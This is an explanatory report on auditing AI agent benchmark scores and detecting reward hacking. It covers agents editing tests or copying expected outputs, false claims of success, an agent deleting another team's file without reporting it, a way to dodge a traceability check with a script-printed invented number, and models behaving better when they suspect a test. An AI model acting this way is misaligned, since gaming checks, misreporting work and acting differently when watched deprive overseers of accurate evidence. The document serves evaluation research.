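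Suppose an agent can solve half of a benchmark's tasks honestly and cheats successfully in 10% of its runs, whatever the task. It scores 55%, so the benchmark overstates its ability by five points even if every task is hackable. But evolutionary search favours any variant that cheats in every run, so the winner of a long search on a hackable benchmark deserves more suspicion than an agent that wasn't selected for its score.

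### Auditing a score after the run

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, propose four checks for deciding whether to believe a score that a benchmark has already recorded:

- Does the benchmark's own grader give the same result when someone reruns it on the saved output?
- Can the answer be traced to work that the agent did?
- Does the agent's final report match what happened?
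- Does the result stay in the same band, such as pass or fail, over five runs?

Language models label some of the evidence by a majority of three votes, but fixed rules produce every verdict. Sediqin and colleagues applied the checks to five agents on each of two benchmarks: Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks graded by scripts, and Terminal-Bench. A pass can fail several checks, so the numbers below overlap.

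| Outcome | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench (180 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the grader did not confirm the pass | 34 | 24 |
| The answer had no traceable source, or nobody could assess it | 31 | 19 |
| The agent made a serious false claim | 7 | 12 |
| The result changed between runs | 20 | 68 |
| The pass cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

These figures do not show that agents gamed most of their passes. On Terminal-Bench, the most common problem was instability. An agent that passes once in five attempts may have solved the task legitimately that time, although a single score would overstate how reliable it is. On Agents' Last Exam, some passes failed the checks only because nobody could rerun the grader, but excluding them raises the share that cleared every check to only 25.7%.

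The traceability check comes closest to detecting objective hacking. Sediqin and colleagues compare the values in an agent's answer with the output of the commands it ran and the material it read. If a correct value appears in neither and the task required a computation, they call the run "gamed". A run with this label may not have been gamed, because the model might have remembered the value or worked it out in its reasoning. On Agents' Last Exam, the check labelled 10.3% of tasks as gamed for Claude Opus 5 and 50.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sediqin and colleagues read the logs for all 49 of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs with this label and agreed with every verdict.

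They also tested the check by inserting correct answers into runs that it had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs when the inserted value had no source, but only 2 of 45 when a script had printed the value. An agent can therefore avoid detection by having a script print an invented number. Few agents have a reason to do this while nobody selects on the check's verdict, but a search that rewarded traceable answers would give them a reason.

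Across 97 tasks on Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 5 made 17 confirmed false claims of success and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 55. About half of Sonnet's were milder overstatements with no concrete defect behind them. None of these claims affected the benchmark's score, so a search guided by that score would not have favored an agent for being more honest.

The stability check is itself noisy. Sonnet's results changed between runs on 25.3% of 87 tasks in one set of experiments and on 46.0% of a 50-task subset in another. Five runs are evidently too few to determine whether an agent is stable on a given task.

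### AI judges and hidden tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first published in November 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on programming problems. Agents worked on 154 problems, one at a time, in a folder with test files they could read and edit. An agent could cheat by copying the expected outputs into its program or changing the tests. To detect this, Gabor and colleagues withheld up to ten tests per problem and had AI judges read each solution.

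On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors as judges, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Hidden tests caught almost nothing that the judges had missed. Some honest programs failed a hidden test because they were slow or mishandled an unusual input, but in three cases Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test with a program that did not solve the problem in general.

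The evidence for the judges is weaker than this comparison suggests. Gabor and colleagues count 12 cases of reward hacking among the 308 submissions used to assess the judges, and only four were on problems with sound tests. The other eight were from a group of nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers. On those problems, it was often unclear what counted as a hack, and the judges disagreed with the human reviewers more often. The reviewers also mainly checked submissions that at least one method had flagged, so they probably would not have found a hack that every method missed.

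*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* used hidden tasks for a different purpose, to test whether a gain carried over to new tasks. Reading a program is a poor way to find out how fast it runs on unfamiliar inputs. A judge is more useful for finding out whether the agent cheated. Two of the four clear hacks in *EvilGenie* failed even the visible tests, so they would not have raised a score, but they were still attempts to cheat that a hidden test could not have revealed.

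The agents in *EvilGenie* also had no incentive to please the judge, while Wahi's prompt search found wording that an AI judge overrated. Hidden tests that run the code are therefore a safer basis for the final score in a long search than a judge's rating. A judge can then examine the programs whose visible and hidden test results differ. Running a few tests also costs less than having a large model read every submission.

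A third method is to plant opportunities to cheat in the tasks, so that a program can detect whenever an agent uses one, without a judge or a hidden test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with Terminal-Bench tasks. Like Wahi's canary, a planted cheat gives clear evidence when an agent takes it, but it gives no such evidence when an agent finds some other exploit.

### A public ranking of cheating

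Gray Swan, an AI safety company, publishes current cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It runs each model as an agent in 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs in which the model cheated in each scenario, and averages those shares. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and reported nothing.

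| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be noise, but smaller differences are less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which covers almost the whole range between GPT-6.2 Sol's rate and Gemini 4 Neon's. The rate also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5's overall rate on *CheatBench* was nearly three times its rate here.

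Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but developers can still optimize for the published score. A company could build similar scenarios and train on them, or test several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. The resulting model might cheat less everywhere, or only in situations that resemble Gray Swan's. The ranking would look the same in both cases, so it will become weaker evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere if developers start competing on it.

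Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Those sales are another reason to want a second source.

### Models that suspect a test

Checking scores more carefully does not help if an agent behaves differently because it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in such an evaluation.

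An agent can consider this possibility without acting on it, and suspicious agents cheated no less than the others on *CheatBench*. But the honesty of the late version of o3 depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

Patching a scorer makes the score a more accurate record of what the agent did in the test. Suppose an agent cheats in 1% of runs when it suspects it is being tested and in 30% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, a perfect scorer will measure a cheating rate of about 2%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real tasks, it will cheat in about 27% of them. Patching the scorer cannot close this gap, because the agent did behave well in nearly every test run.

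In this example, the test is misleading because the agent suspects an evaluation much more often in tests than in real work. If it were equally suspicious in both, the test would not be misleading in this way, so the 96% should be compared with a figure from ordinary use.

An evaluator could try to avoid the problem by counting only runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. At a suspicion rate of 96%, 500 runs leave about 20. If the agent misbehaves in 5% of such runs, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 will show it. The model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

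Ofria solved a similar problem by measuring his organisms in the environment where he wanted to limit them, instead of in a separate test. The equivalent for AI agents is to monitor their real work, usually by having another AI model read their actions and written reasoning. But AISI's testing indicates that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Training a model not to mention tests would lower the 96% figure, but the model might recognise tests as often as before, and evaluators would lose their main way of telling whether it does.
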